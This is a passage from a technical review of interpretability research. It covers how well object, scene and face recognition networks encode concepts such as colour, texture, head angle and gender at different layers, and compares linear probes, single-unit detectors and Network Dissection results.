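| All 25 | 89.0% | 87.2% | 87.7% | 86.9% |

Adding the other layers to fc7 raised the score by 1.3 points on average. The gain came from colours and textures, while fc6 or fc7 alone did better for patterns and shapes. The sparse probe and the SVMs use different fitting methods, so some of these small differences may come from the fitting rather than the layers. Escorcia and colleagues did not fit a probe to any convolutional layer alone, so the table can't show whether conv3, for example, is better than fc7 for colours.

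They instead used the weights to examine where the selected activations were. After adjusting for layer size, they found 18% in fc6, 21% in fc7 and 22% in fc8, compared with 6% to 11% in each convolutional layer. Together, the top three layers had 61% by count and 58% by the size of the weights.

After the adjustment for layer size, an activation in fc7 was about three times as likely to be selected as one in conv1. But conv1 has 290,400 activations and fc7 has only 4,096, so undoing the adjustment suggests that roughly 70% of the selected activations were in the first two layers and about 4% in the top three. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted results show where an attribute is easiest to read, because a sparse fit tends to keep only one of two activations that contain the same information. A layer can therefore have few selected activations and still represent the attribute well.

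The lower convolutional layers contributed more to colours such as "blue" and "orange", which agrees with Ozeki and Okatani's curve for "blue". The higher layers contributed more to textures such as "furry", "metallic" and "wooden".

### Switching off the selected activations

Predicting an attribute from activations can't show that the network uses it, so Escorcia and colleagues set the selected activations for all 25 attributes to zero. They then measured how often the correct class was still among the network's five highest scores on ImageNet's validation pictures. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen activations in each layer to zero and averaged the results of ten runs.

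Accuracy fell steeply in both cases, but removing the selected activations reduced it more, by over 20 additional points in some settings. At μ = 100 the comparison was no longer informative, because the procedure removed more than 80% of fc6 and fc7 and the network could no longer distinguish classes.

They also removed the activations for small groups of attributes and ranked the classes by the change in average precision.

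| Attributes removed | Classes that lost most | Some of the least affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Furry, black, brown | Indri (−0.50), Chesapeake Bay retriever (−0.38), gazelle and Irish setter (both −0.33) | Bathtub (+0.04), chain (+0.05) |
| Red, orange, yellow, green | Butternut squash (−0.50), pomegranate (−0.42), acorn and spaghetti squash (both −0.36) | Analog clock (+0.05), American chameleon (+0.05) |
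| Shiny, metallic, grey | Crane (−0.63), police van (−0.58), yawl and bobsled (both −0.51) | Hamster (−0.03), weasel (−0.03) |

Most of the classes that the network recognized less well after an attribute's activations were removed do have that attribute. The American chameleon is harder to explain, because it is often green, yet removing the activations for "green" did not make the network worse at recognizing it.

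This early test of whether the network uses attributes shows that the selected activations matter for classification, but it is less clear that they matter because they represent attributes. Some of them are class scores in fc8, and Escorcia and colleagues don't mention leaving these intact. Setting the score for "Irish setter" to zero would impair recognition of that class whether or not the network uses fur to identify it. The random control is also weak, because activations that help predict anything are likely to be more active and more informative than random ones. A stricter control would remove activations chosen to predict something unrelated to the 25 attributes. Because the procedure changed all the layers together, it can't show at which layer the network uses an attribute.

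### Recognising the attribute or the category

A probe for "has head" can succeed by adding up evidence for dogs, horses and people. If a layer had one activation for each category, a probe could do the same for any property that is fixed for each category, even "has a name that begins with a vowel", which isn't visible in a picture.

Lampert and colleagues had proposed a method that does this on purpose, called indirect attribute prediction. It first estimates the probability of each known category k for a picture x, then combines these into a probability for attribute a:

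p(a | x) = Σₖ p(a | k) p(k | x).

Escorcia and colleagues' fc8 results suggest how well attributes can be predicted from object classes in AlexNet. A probe on the 1,000 class scores alone averaged 86.9%, only 0.8 points below the best hidden layer they tested. For textures, the class scores beat fc6 and fc7. The scores contain more than the name of the winning class, since a red cup might slightly raise the scores of other red things. Still, a probe could predict "furry" from a hidden layer just by using information about dog breeds.

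The clearest example of the problem is "hands", a label that only primates have in Animals with Attributes. When Ozeki and Okatani looked at the pictures that most activated the best unit for this label, the unit seemed to detect primates, and they thought it unlikely that it detected hands at all. A vector computed from these labels might therefore represent "primate" instead of "hands", and the dataset provides no way to tell which.

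"Black" has the worst score of all 85 attributes, but this doesn't show that AlexNet represents black poorly, because the labels are wrong for some pictures. Sheep are labelled "black" because some sheep are black, so a white sheep in a photograph counts as a black animal. A unit that detects black accurately would therefore score badly. With labels for individual pictures, Escorcia and colleagues' probes averaged 90.5% on colours.

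Both groups tested probes on categories that were not used to fit them, which rules out probes that only memorised which animals have a label. A probe for an arbitrary property, such as the first letter of the animal's name, should therefore drop to chance. But the test can't separate an attribute from a group of similar categories. A probe for "primate", fitted on other primates, would recognise the chimpanzee and score well on "hands", so the 96.1% for "hands" is not evidence that fc7 represents hands. The result for "stripes" is harder to explain this way, because zebras, raccoons, tigers and skunks don't form a natural group. The categories were also new only to the probe, not to the network. Zebra and killer whale, for instance, are in Escorcia and colleagues' data and among the 1,000 classes on which AlexNet was trained.

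In *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014) measured how much accuracy attribute classifiers lose on new categories. They used hand-made features, so their results are more about how to fit probes than about what networks represent. On Animals with Attributes, ordinary logistic regression had a mean average precision of 0.669 on familiar animals and 0.537 on new ones. They then changed the fitting to discourage classifiers for unrelated attributes, such as "brown" and "furry", from using the same features. This lowered the score on familiar animals to 0.648 and raised it on new ones to 0.550. Ordinary probes had evidently gained some accuracy from correlations that hold only among familiar animals.

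The drop was small, and correlated attributes may not explain all of it. An attribute can also look different in a new category. Chen and Grauman (2014) give the example of a fluffy dog and a fluffy towel.

Jayaraman and colleagues' pair of attributes also casts doubt on how Escorcia and colleagues interpreted one of their findings. The probes for "furry", "black" and "brown" had similar weights, which they took as a hint that the network efficiently encodes attributes that occur together. The weights would also be similar if the probe for "furry" partly detected brown.

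Removing activations also doesn't show whether the probe for "furry" selected activations that detect fur or ones that detect dogs. In either case, setting them to zero would be expected to make dogs harder to recognise, with Irish setters among the worst-affected classes.

A better test uses pictures in which the attribute varies while the category stays the same. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues had used this idea to train classifiers in *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (2009). They worried that a classifier for "wheel" would learn "metallic", because the wheels in their training pictures were all on metal vehicles. So they selected features that distinguish cars with visible wheels from cars without, did the same for buses and other vehicles, and trained the classifier on only those features. In a second dataset, the true correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.17. The correlation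 between the predictions for the two attributes was 0.56 with ordinary classifiers and 0.28 with the selected features.

This test doesn't work on Animals with Attributes, because all pictures of the same kind of animal have the same labels. Escorcia and colleagues used labels that vary within categories, but they reported no scores for pictures of the same category.

The problem also affects networks newer than AlexNet. In 2025, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke published *Probing the Probes*, which tested probes for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet-50, a deeper network trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they fitted an ordinary probe, collected pictures that it wrongly labelled as containing the concept, and fitted a second probe to recognise those mistakes. None of the pictures used to fit the second probe contained the concept, yet it detected the concept with 74% accuracy,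 against 81% for the first probe and 50% for guessing. Some of this agreement follows from the design, because the researchers used the first probe to select the second one's examples. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes the confusion with categories more directly, in models that combine vision and language. Attribute probes fitted to a few labelled pictures relied mostly on the identity of the object.

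A score that rises with depth is therefore an ambiguous guide to which layer to choose. Object categories become easier to separate towards the output, so a probe that relies on them will improve with depth even if the representation of the attribute doesn't. Ozeki and Okatani's curve for "hands" may only reflect how well each layer separates primates from other animals, in which case choosing the layer where it peaks would give the best layer for "primate".

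## 2014–2021: Face recognition networks and the attributes they lose

Training an object classifier is unlikely to remove information about stripes, because stripes help it to recognise zebras. Engineers train a face recognition network, by contrast, on many photographs of each person, and it must give the same answer whether or not the person is smiling. If this training removes information the task doesn't need, "smiling" should be harder to read from the late layers than from the middle ones.

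Faces also offer a better test than animals because the same person appears with and without glasses, so a probe can't detect glasses just by recognising the person. But a probe for lipstick could still succeed by recognising women.

Each class in training is a person, but rarely one the network must recognise later. Users therefore remove the output layer and compare faces by the activations of the last hidden layer, which face researchers call the embedding.

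### Gender, race and sunglasses in an identity network

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, trained a network to tell 8,000 celebrities apart, with about 20 photographs of each. It had four convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, FC. Besides the usual classification objective, they minimised

Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the FC activations for two photographs of the same person. The effect on a linear probe follows directly. The probe's scores for the two photographs differ by w · (hᵢ − hⱼ), which is never larger than ‖w‖ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖. As training shrinks the distance between the photographs, it also shrinks the room for a probe to tell a smiling picture from a serious one. Larger weights can compensate, but they magnify every other difference too. Gender doesn't normally change between photographs of one person, so this objective gives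 no reason to remove it.

Liu and colleagues then looked for concepts in single FC units before the network had any training on attributes. For each unit, they averaged the faces that produced high, medium and low activations. The average face gradually changed gender across these levels for one unit, and race for another. They judged the averages by eye, so the results suggest what the units respond to, but they did not measure how reliably the units do so.

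They also compared FC with the last two convolutional layers. FC was best for attributes tied to identity, such as gender and race, but relatively weak for expressions, hats and sunglasses. They plotted only some of the attributes, but the result fits the algebra and means that no single layer of this network was best for every concept.

The same paper introduced CelebA, a dataset that most later work on face attributes has used. It contains about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities. Each photograph has yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes.

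### Spatial layout and depth

Zhong, Sullivan and Li (2016), in *Face Attribute Prediction Using Off-the-Shelf CNN Features*, predicted all 40 attributes from the layers of a network trained to identify people. The network used a design from Google's FaceNet followed by two fully connected layers, and they trained it on 350,000 photographs of about 10,000 people. They then fitted linear SVMs to four representations of each face: the outputs of the two fully connected layers, and two versions of the last convolutional layer, with each map max-pooled to either a 3 × 3 grid or a single number. They averaged the accuracy on faces with and without the attribute, so an SVM that always outputs "no" would score 50%. LFWA is a smaller collection of 13,233 photographs with the same 40 labels.

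| Description of the face | Numbers per face | CelebA | LFWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer, 3 × 3 grid | 2,304 | 86% | 85% |
| Last convolutional layer, pooled to 1 × 1 | 256 | 82% | 81% |
| First fully connected layer | 512 | 83% | 83% |
| Last fully connected layer | 512 | 82% | 82% |

Depth alone can't explain why the grid from the earlier layer scores higher in the table. The 1 × 1 version comes from the same layer, yet on CelebA it scores no better than the last fully connected layer. A researcher who pooled each map to one number would rank the last convolutional layer below the first fully connected layer, but keeping the grid would reverse that ranking.

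Layout is especially useful here because Zhong and colleagues aligned the faces before running the network, so the mouth falls in roughly the same grid cell in every image. If a filter responds to dark openings, a high value in the lower middle of the grid suggests an open mouth. After pooling to 1 × 1, the same value could come from a nostril or an eye.

The control isn't perfect, because the grid also has nine times as many numbers as the pooled version. Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison on four networks, some with much larger fully connected layers:

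| Network | Units in each fully connected layer | Attributes best read from the grid | From 1 × 1 | From the first fully connected layer | From the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet design, 8,000 people | 512 | 33 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| FaceNet design, 10,000 people | 1,024 | 31 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| VGG design, 10,000 people | 4,096 | 28 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| VGG-Face, a public model | 4,096 | 37 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

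The grid still gave better predictions for most attributes when the fully connected layers had 4,096 units, so the number of activations doesn't fully explain its advantage. But counting attributes overstates that advantage. In VGG-Face, choosing the best description for each attribute gave an average accuracy of 86%, against 85% for the last layer alone. The gap was large for five attributes, which were easier to read from the convolutional features than from the last layer: bags under the eyes, blur, a slightly open mouth, pale skin and narrow eyes. Most of these can change with expression, lighting or camera focus while the person stays the same.

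In a companion study, *Leveraging Mid-Level Deep Representations For Predicting Face Attributes in the Wild*, Zhong, Sullivan and Li (2016) reduced the outputs of convolutional layers two through six to the same 3 × 3 grid. This separates the effect of depth from that of spatial layout more cleanly.

| Layer | CelebA | LFWA |
|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 89% | 83% |
| conv3 | 90% | 86% |
| conv4 | 90% | 86% |
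| conv5 | 90% | 86% |
| conv6 | 90% | 85% |
| First fully connected | 87% | 82% |
| Last fully connected | 88% | 81% |

With the layout held fixed, average accuracy hardly changes from conv3 to conv6. It falls only at the fully connected layers, by almost 20 points for attributes that describe mouth movements. The network could have kept the position of the mouth at that stage, since no pooling step removed it and a fully connected layer has separate weights for every position. But the task did little to reward this, and the network had only 512 units to encode the information.

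By these averages, the choice of convolutional layer in such a network matters less than keeping the spatial grid, but results vary by attribute. Conv2, for example, did well on rosy cheeks but poorly on hair attributes.

### Every layer of a ResNet-50

Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, examined a much deeper network, a ResNet-50. They trained it on identities six times from different random starting points and tested every convolutional layer for the 40 CelebA attributes. For each attribute, they fit a classifier on 2,048 faces and evaluated it on 6,144, half of them with the attribute.

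Some layers have more than 800,000 activations, too many for most methods to handle with so few faces. Diniz and Schwartz therefore used partial least squares, which reduces the activations to a few numbers chosen for their relation to the label:

1. Measure how strongly each activation varies together with the label, and use these covariances as weights w₁.
2. Compute the score w₁ · h for every face, then subtract from the activations and the labels whatever this score predicts.
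3. Repeat on the remainder until each face has eight scores.
4. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to the eight scores of the faces with the attribute and another to those without it, and assign each new face to the more probable group.

Because half the faces have the attribute, w₁ points from the average activations of faces without it to the average activations of faces with it. This makes w₁ a simple concept vector. The classifier in step 4, quadratic discriminant analysis, can draw a curved boundary, so the method is slightly more flexible than a linear probe.

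Most attributes became little or no easier to predict after the first few layers. Others, including pale skin, blur, narrow eyes and an open mouth, became harder to predict with depth. Diniz and Schwartz explain that these attributes vary between photographs of the same person. In CelebA, for example, "pale skin" partly reflects how brightly a photograph is lit.

The falling curves also had a sawtooth shape, which was fainter in the other curves. A ResNet-50 consists of blocks of three convolutional layers. The first two have fewer filters, and the third restores the original number. A skip connection then adds the block's input h to the result F(h). Accuracy usually peaked at this sum and dipped at the two narrow layers.

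The data processing inequality allows this. Both the narrow layers and the sum are computed from h, so neither can contain more information about the attribute than h does. But the sum receives h directly as well as through the narrow layers, so it can contain information they have lost. In a ResNet, a concept vector computed inside a block may therefore be much worse than one computed at the block's output, only a layer or two away. A dip inside a block doesn't mean the network has discarded the attribute.

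Diniz and Schwartz compared the best layer and the best single neuron (one filter at one position) for each attribute with the same networks after fine-tuning on all 40 attributes. They made the comparison on CelebA's separate test set.

| Attribute | Best layer | Best neuron | Fine-tuned on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.7% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 98.3% | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| Hat | 97.5% | 96.3% | 98.9% |
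| Smiling | 90.4% | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Blurry | 83.4% | 69.8% | 95.2% |
| Narrow eyes | 71.3% | 75.2% | 85.6% |
| Necklace | 62.7% | 54.7% | 86.2% |
| Average of all 40 | 83.1% | 77.4% | 90.2% |

Diniz and Schwartz chose neurons on validation faces and scored them on test faces, so their single-neuron results are more trustworthy than those of Ozeki and Okatani, who chose and scored units on the same pictures. One neuron identified gender with 96.2% accuracy, even though the network was trained without gender labels.

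The results for rare attributes need more caution, because the test figures appear to be plain accuracies. Only about 5% of CelebA faces wear a hat, so always answering "no" would nearly match the best neuron's 96.3%. It would also score close to the fine-tuned networks' 86.2% for necklaces and 95.2% for blurriness, since about one face in eight wears a necklace and one in twenty is blurry. The fine-tuned networks could gain accuracy by learning these frequencies, while the layer classifiers were trained on samples in which half the faces had the attribute. The seven-point gap in the averages therefore probably exaggerates how much attribute information the identity network lacks.

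Diniz and Schwartz also found that some of the neurons that best separated faces with eyeglasses from faces without them were most active when there were no eyeglasses. Searching for the pictures that most activate such a neuron would not reveal that it distinguishes faces by eyeglasses.

### Why early layers do so well

Surprisingly, layers that detect little more than edges and colours predict attributes almost as well as deep layers. Diniz and Schwartz consider two explanations. The early layers may already represent meaningful properties, or they may have so many activations that any simple attribute is separable, whatever the network has learned.

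Having many dimensions makes it easy to fit the 2,048 training faces, but that alone doesn't help with new ones. A more plausible version of the second explanation is that any large collection of simple measurements would be enough to predict the attributes. In an aligned photograph, for example, the brightness of the pixels near the top is a good indication of whether the hair is grey. Testing this would require training the same classifiers on raw pixels or on the outputs of an untrained network, and Diniz and Schwartz report neither test. They object that high dimensionality doesn't explain why grey hair is easier to predict than brown hair, but brown may be harder to distinguish from its neighbours, black and blond, in any set of measurements.

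In a more informative experiment, they kept only the eight neurons in each layer that contributed most to the eight scores. In the middle of the network, these eight did about as well as the whole layer, so high accuracy there doesn't depend on having hundreds of thousands of activations. In the first layers, eight neurons did much worse than the whole layer. Using eight whole filters instead narrowed the gap, probably because a single early neuron depends on only a small patch of the face. But eight early filters still supply many activations, so this result doesn't rule out the second explanation for the early layers.

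In the last layers, too, eight neurons did much worse than the whole layer on most attributes. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that late neurons specialise in identities, which spreads information about each attribute over many neurons. If so, a search for single units would underestimate what a linear probe can read from the late layers.

### Head angle during training

Comparing layers can't fully show that training removes an attribute, because layers also differ in size and layout. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, also followed one layer through training. They studied yaw, the angle by which the head turns left or right, along with age and sex. Their main measure, "expressivity", comes from a second, small neural network that estimates the mutual information between activations and an attribute. Because the small network can miss information,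 expressivity can rise with depth even though mutual information can't. As a check, they fitted linear regressions to 3,000 faces and measured the error on 2,000 others. These are the results for a ResNet-101:

| Layer and stage of training | Error in yaw | Expressivity of yaw |
|---|---|---|
| Middle convolutional layer, fully trained | 11.42° | 1.36 |
| Late convolutional layer, fully trained | 8.64° | 1.48 |
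| Final pooling layer, fully trained | 11.57° | 1.23 |
| Last hidden layer, after 25,000 steps | 9.40° | 1.13 |
| Last hidden layer, after 100,000 steps | 11.27° | 0.68 |
| Last hidden layer, after 200,000 steps | 11.65° | 0.59 |

Among the layers of the trained network, the error rises most at the pooling step, which removes spatial layout. This repeats the pattern Zhong and colleagues found, and by itself it is weak evidence about the effect of the task. The last three rows are stronger evidence because they come from the same layer, with the same 512 activations and no change in layout, and yaw still became harder to read as the network learned to recognise people. The error for age barely changed, from 8.06 years after 50,000 steps to 8.11 after 200,000.

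An automatic system labeled yaw, age and sex, so some of the error may come from its labels. The two measures also disagree in places. Between the pooling layer and the last hidden layer, expressivity halved while the linear error barely changed. The linear result matters more for finding a concept vector.

Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, tested the effect of the task by experiment. They used an image generator to make faces of 10,000 artificial people, varying one attribute at a time while identity stayed fixed, and fine-tuned two recognition networks on each set. They then made small changes to an attribute and recorded the direction in which each embedding moved. If v and v′ are the directions for two nearby embeddings, both scaled to length 1, their measure is the average of

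1 − v · v′.

The measure is 0 when changing the attribute moves nearby embeddings in the same direction and about 1 when the directions are unrelated. When the value is low, one concept vector can represent the change in many pictures. Each attribute, such as illumination, had the highest value, and so the least consistent direction, in the network fine-tuned to ignore it.

Before this fine-tuning, head angle and age had the most consistent directions of the attributes tested, while contrast and illumination had the least. This seems to conflict with Dhar and colleagues' finding that yaw was the attribute most reduced in the last hidden layer. The reason may be that the studies used different networks, or that a direction can remain consistent even when movement along it is small, but neither study establishes which.

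Networks that recognise people by their whole bodies show a similar pattern. In *AttriBE*, Pal, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured expressivity in three vision transformers trained for this task. In the network with the clearest trend, expressivity for yaw peaked at about 0.75 in the middle layers and fell to about 0.4 in the last layer, while expressivity for body mass index rose from about 0.6 to more than 1.2. Body shape changes little between photographs of the same person, so it helps with the task. But when they tested one of the networks on a dataset that includes infrared pictures, expressivity tended to rise with depth for the attributes, including yaw. So the layer where expressivity peaks for an attribute can depend on the pictures as well as the training task.

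### Attributes that remain in the embedding

Face recognition networks don't completely lose most of these attributes. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) tried to predict 113 attributes from the embeddings of two widely used networks, FaceNet and ArcFace. For 39 attributes, balanced accuracy exceeded 90% on people not used for fitting. For another 35, it exceeded 90% only when they excluded the half of the predictions in which their classifier was least confident. Many of the easiest attributes to predict were changeable, such as hairstyle, beard, make-up and glasses. The classifier was a neural network with hidden layers, so these results don't show that a linear probe would do as well. Terhörst and colleagues also warn that a failed prediction doesn't prove that the information is absent.

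These findings contradict a simple division between attributes that are part of a person's identity and those that aren't. In *Walk and Learn*, Wang, Cheng and Feris (2016) fine-tuned a network to predict attributes. Starting from weights trained to tell people apart, instead of random weights, raised accuracy from 81% to 88% for eyeglasses and from 82% to 91% for hats. These results fit poorly with the paper's statement that networks trained on identities fail to encode eyewear and hats.

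A likely reason, according to Diniz and Schwartz, is that people have favourite accessories. If someone wears glasses in 29 of 30 training photographs, glasses are good evidence of who it is. Diniz and Schwartz also conclude that the network uses glasses to recognise people, but they never altered its representation of glasses to see whether its answers changed.

Leroy and colleagues tested the general idea on 1,965 celebrities with about 30 photographs each. They used entropy to measure how much each attribute's label varies within one person's photographs. For example, a person who smiles in half of their photographs has an entropy of 1 bit for smiling, and a person who wears glasses in 29 of 30 has an entropy of 0.21 bits for glasses. They then took one photograph per person and compared the embedding distances between people who share a label with those between people who don't. In all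 five networks, attributes that varied less within a person had a stronger effect on these distances, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.66.

In *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026), for example, classifiers given only the attribute labels for hair verified identity with 79.8% accuracy. Keeping information about hair colour and style would therefore help a network trained on similar photographs to identify people, even though both can change quickly.

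Many attributes are also available to linear methods. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, fitted a linear map W from face embeddings to the embeddings of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They used pairs of embeddings of the same photograph and no attribute labels. A text query such as "a person wearing eyeglasses" could then search a gallery of face embeddings. Apart from constants and a rescaling of each face's result, the score for an embedding h and a query with CLIP embedding t is

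(hW) · t = h · (Wt),

so Wt is in effect a concept vector in the last hidden layer of the face network. On 22 queries about CelebA attributes, the best face network reached a mean average precision of 0.542, against 0.555 for CLIP's own embeddings of the photographs and 0.202 for a random map. The map can't add information about the face, so the attributes must already have been readable in the embedding. But this is an average over the queries, and CLIP itself is far from perfect at them. It leaves open how well the embedding represents an open mouth, for which Zhong and colleagues found the convolutional layers so much better.

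## 2014–2020: Single units that detect concepts

Before Diniz and Schwartz described their gender neuron, a group at MIT had been collecting similar cases since 2014, mostly in networks that recognise places. They searched for units that respond to one nameable thing, such as a lamp or a bed, and counted them in each layer. These counts don't reliably show which layer to use for a concept vector, because a layer can lose most of its concept-detecting units without any change in what a linear probe can detect in it.

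### One architecture, two training tasks

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One was trained to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, and the other to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom and art gallery, from 2.4 million pictures in the Places collection. The Places labels named no objects.

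They first tested which parts of a picture the scene network needs to recognise the scene. Starting with pictures in which people had outlined every object, they removed one object at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene. They stopped when the network no longer recognised the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedrooms, the walls in 28% and a window in 21%. The network's classification evidently depends on the pixels that show the bed, but this doesn't show that any unit represents beds.

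To find out what a single unit responds to, they measured which part of a picture affects it:

1. From 200,000 pictures, they chose the ones that activate the unit most.
2. They covered a patch of 11 × 11 pixels with random values and recorded how much the activation changed. They repeated this every three pixels, which took about 5,000 altered copies of each picture.
3. They centred each map of changes on the place where the unit had been most active, then averaged the maps.

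The resulting regions were much smaller than the filter sizes allow. After the pooling step that follows conv5, an activation can depend on a patch 195 pixels wide, about three-quarters of the picture's area. The measured regions in the scene network averaged 72 pixels wide, about a tenth of the area.

For each unit, crowd workers then looked at the 60 pictures that activated it most, with only the relevant region visible. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The share of pictures that fitted is the unit's precision. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, and Zhou and colleagues analysed only these.

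In both networks, detectors for colours and simple elements were most common in the early layers, and object detectors became more common in later layers. The scene network had more object detectors than the object network, which had more detectors for parts of objects. Of the scene network's 256 units after conv5, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. In the object network, 15 responded to dogs, which matches the many dog breeds among its classes.

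The training task seems to determine which detectors appear. For each object, Zhou and colleagues counted the scene classes for which it was the most informative clue. This count correlated at 0.84 with the number of units that detect the object, while the object's frequency in the pictures correlated at only 0.54.

### Network Dissection

Asking people about every unit is slow, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming. They merged several labelled collections into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including 11 colours, 47 textures and 584 objects. Most of its labels apply to individual pixels, so they show where in a picture a concept is. The method treats each unit as if its job were to outline a concept:

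1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's map of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and mark the pixels above the threshold. This gives a mask M.
4. For each concept, compare M with the area L that people labelled, using the total overlap divided by the total area that either one covers:

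   IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|.

5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU ("intersection over union"), and count it as a detector if this value is above 0.04.

To score a whole layer, they count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the mask and the labelled area are equally large, only about 8% of each has to overlap. But the threshold in step 2 makes the cut-off difficult to reach for common concepts. Since the mask covers about 0.5% of all positions, a colour that fills an eighth of all pixels could score at most 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04, even if the unit never responded to anything else. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found that looser thresholds cause more units to be labelled as colour or texture detectors. One unit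 that had matched paintings and another that had matched horses both became "brown" detectors.

The longer version also reports how many units in the scene-trained AlexNet had a description that human raters confirmed. The last row of the table shows how often raters accepted the automatic name for these units.

| Type of concept | conv1 (96 units) | conv2 (256) | conv3 (384) | conv4 (384) | conv5 (256) |
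|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Automatic name accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colour units fall from 38% of the units in conv1 to 5% in conv5, while object units rise from 2% to 45%. The automatic names for units are least reliable in conv1, where raters rejected most of the names.

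The detectors come from training. When Bau and colleagues examined snapshots of one network during training, they found that object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps. They also tested an AlexNet with random weights but didn't discuss its result. The self-supervised networks they dissected, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that had learned to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since its input contained no colour.

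### Rotating a layer

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If so, random directions in activation space should match as many concepts as single units do. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of conv5 in the scene-trained AlexNet. They replaced each list of activations a with Qa, where Q is a random rotation, and dissected the 256 new "units". The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and by less when the rotation was smaller.

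The disagreement may arise partly because looking only at the strongest responses is misleading. Zhou, Bau and colleagues show an example with a random combination of units. The pictures it responds to most strongly all seem to contain heads, but over the whole dataset it matches heads less well than a single unit does.

A linear probe works equally well after the rotation, because rotating its weights along with the activations leaves its outputs unchanged. Suppose a layer has two units, where a₁ detects red and a₂ detects round things. Rotating the layer by 45° turns them into (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2, neither of which detects only red or only roundness. But subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives back a₁ exactly, so the rotated concept vector for "red" detects red as well as the original did.

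The later layers of a network can also adapt to a rotation of the earlier layers' output. Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the three fully connected layers of a scene network from scratch, once on the original output of the convolutional layers and once on a rotated version. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original output and 51.7% with the rotated version.

Unit counts and concept vectors therefore measure different things about a layer. A good detector shows that a probe can read the concept there, since the probe can put all its weight on that unit. But the absence of a detector is very weak evidence that the concept can't be read. The fall from 36 colour units in conv1 to 12 in conv5 is no reason to compute a colour vector in conv1 rather than in a later layer, and Escorcia and colleagues' probes read colours well even from fc7. The argument does not apply to their attribute-centric nodes,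 because the sparse fit that selects them limits Σ|wₖ|, which changes under rotation.

### Why concepts line up with units

The training labels don't require each unit to detect one concept, so the 80% drop needs an explanation. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, point to ReLU, which acts on each unit separately. Reordering the units, or multiplying each by a positive number, has the same effect before ReLU as after it. Rotations generally don't have this property, so ReLU makes the directions of single units different from all others.

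They repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. Rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in a ResNet-50 without ReLU at the outputs of its blocks. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks an activation function there, the number rose. Both of these networks had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50 before rotation. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides further support for the activation function's role. With activation functions designed to favour other directions, activations clustered around those directions instead of around single units.

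Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe the evidence on whether units are special as mixed, and differences in architecture may be part of the reason. Training settings also affect the number of detectors. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, the number of detectors fell considerably, although accuracy was 50.5% with it and 50.0% without it. Two layers can therefore have very different numbers of detectors for reasons that have little to do with how much they represent.

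### Concepts spread over several filters

How much does a search of single units miss? Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best single filter for each Broden concept with a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used two tasks. In segmentation, the combination had to outline the concept, and its score at each position was

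σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ > Tₖ]),

where the bracket is 1 if filter k is above its threshold and 0 if it isn't. In classification, it had to decide whether the picture contained the concept, using each filter's average activation. The second version is an ordinary linear probe on a pooled layer. In both, the weights w form a concept vector.

On average, the combinations did better than the best single filter in every convolutional layer, and for some colours they scored up to four times as high. In conv5 they at least matched the best filter for 76% of concepts in segmentation and 88% in classification. The classification combinations did worse than a single filter for 133 concepts in conv5. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training pictures, so the combinations had probably overfitted.

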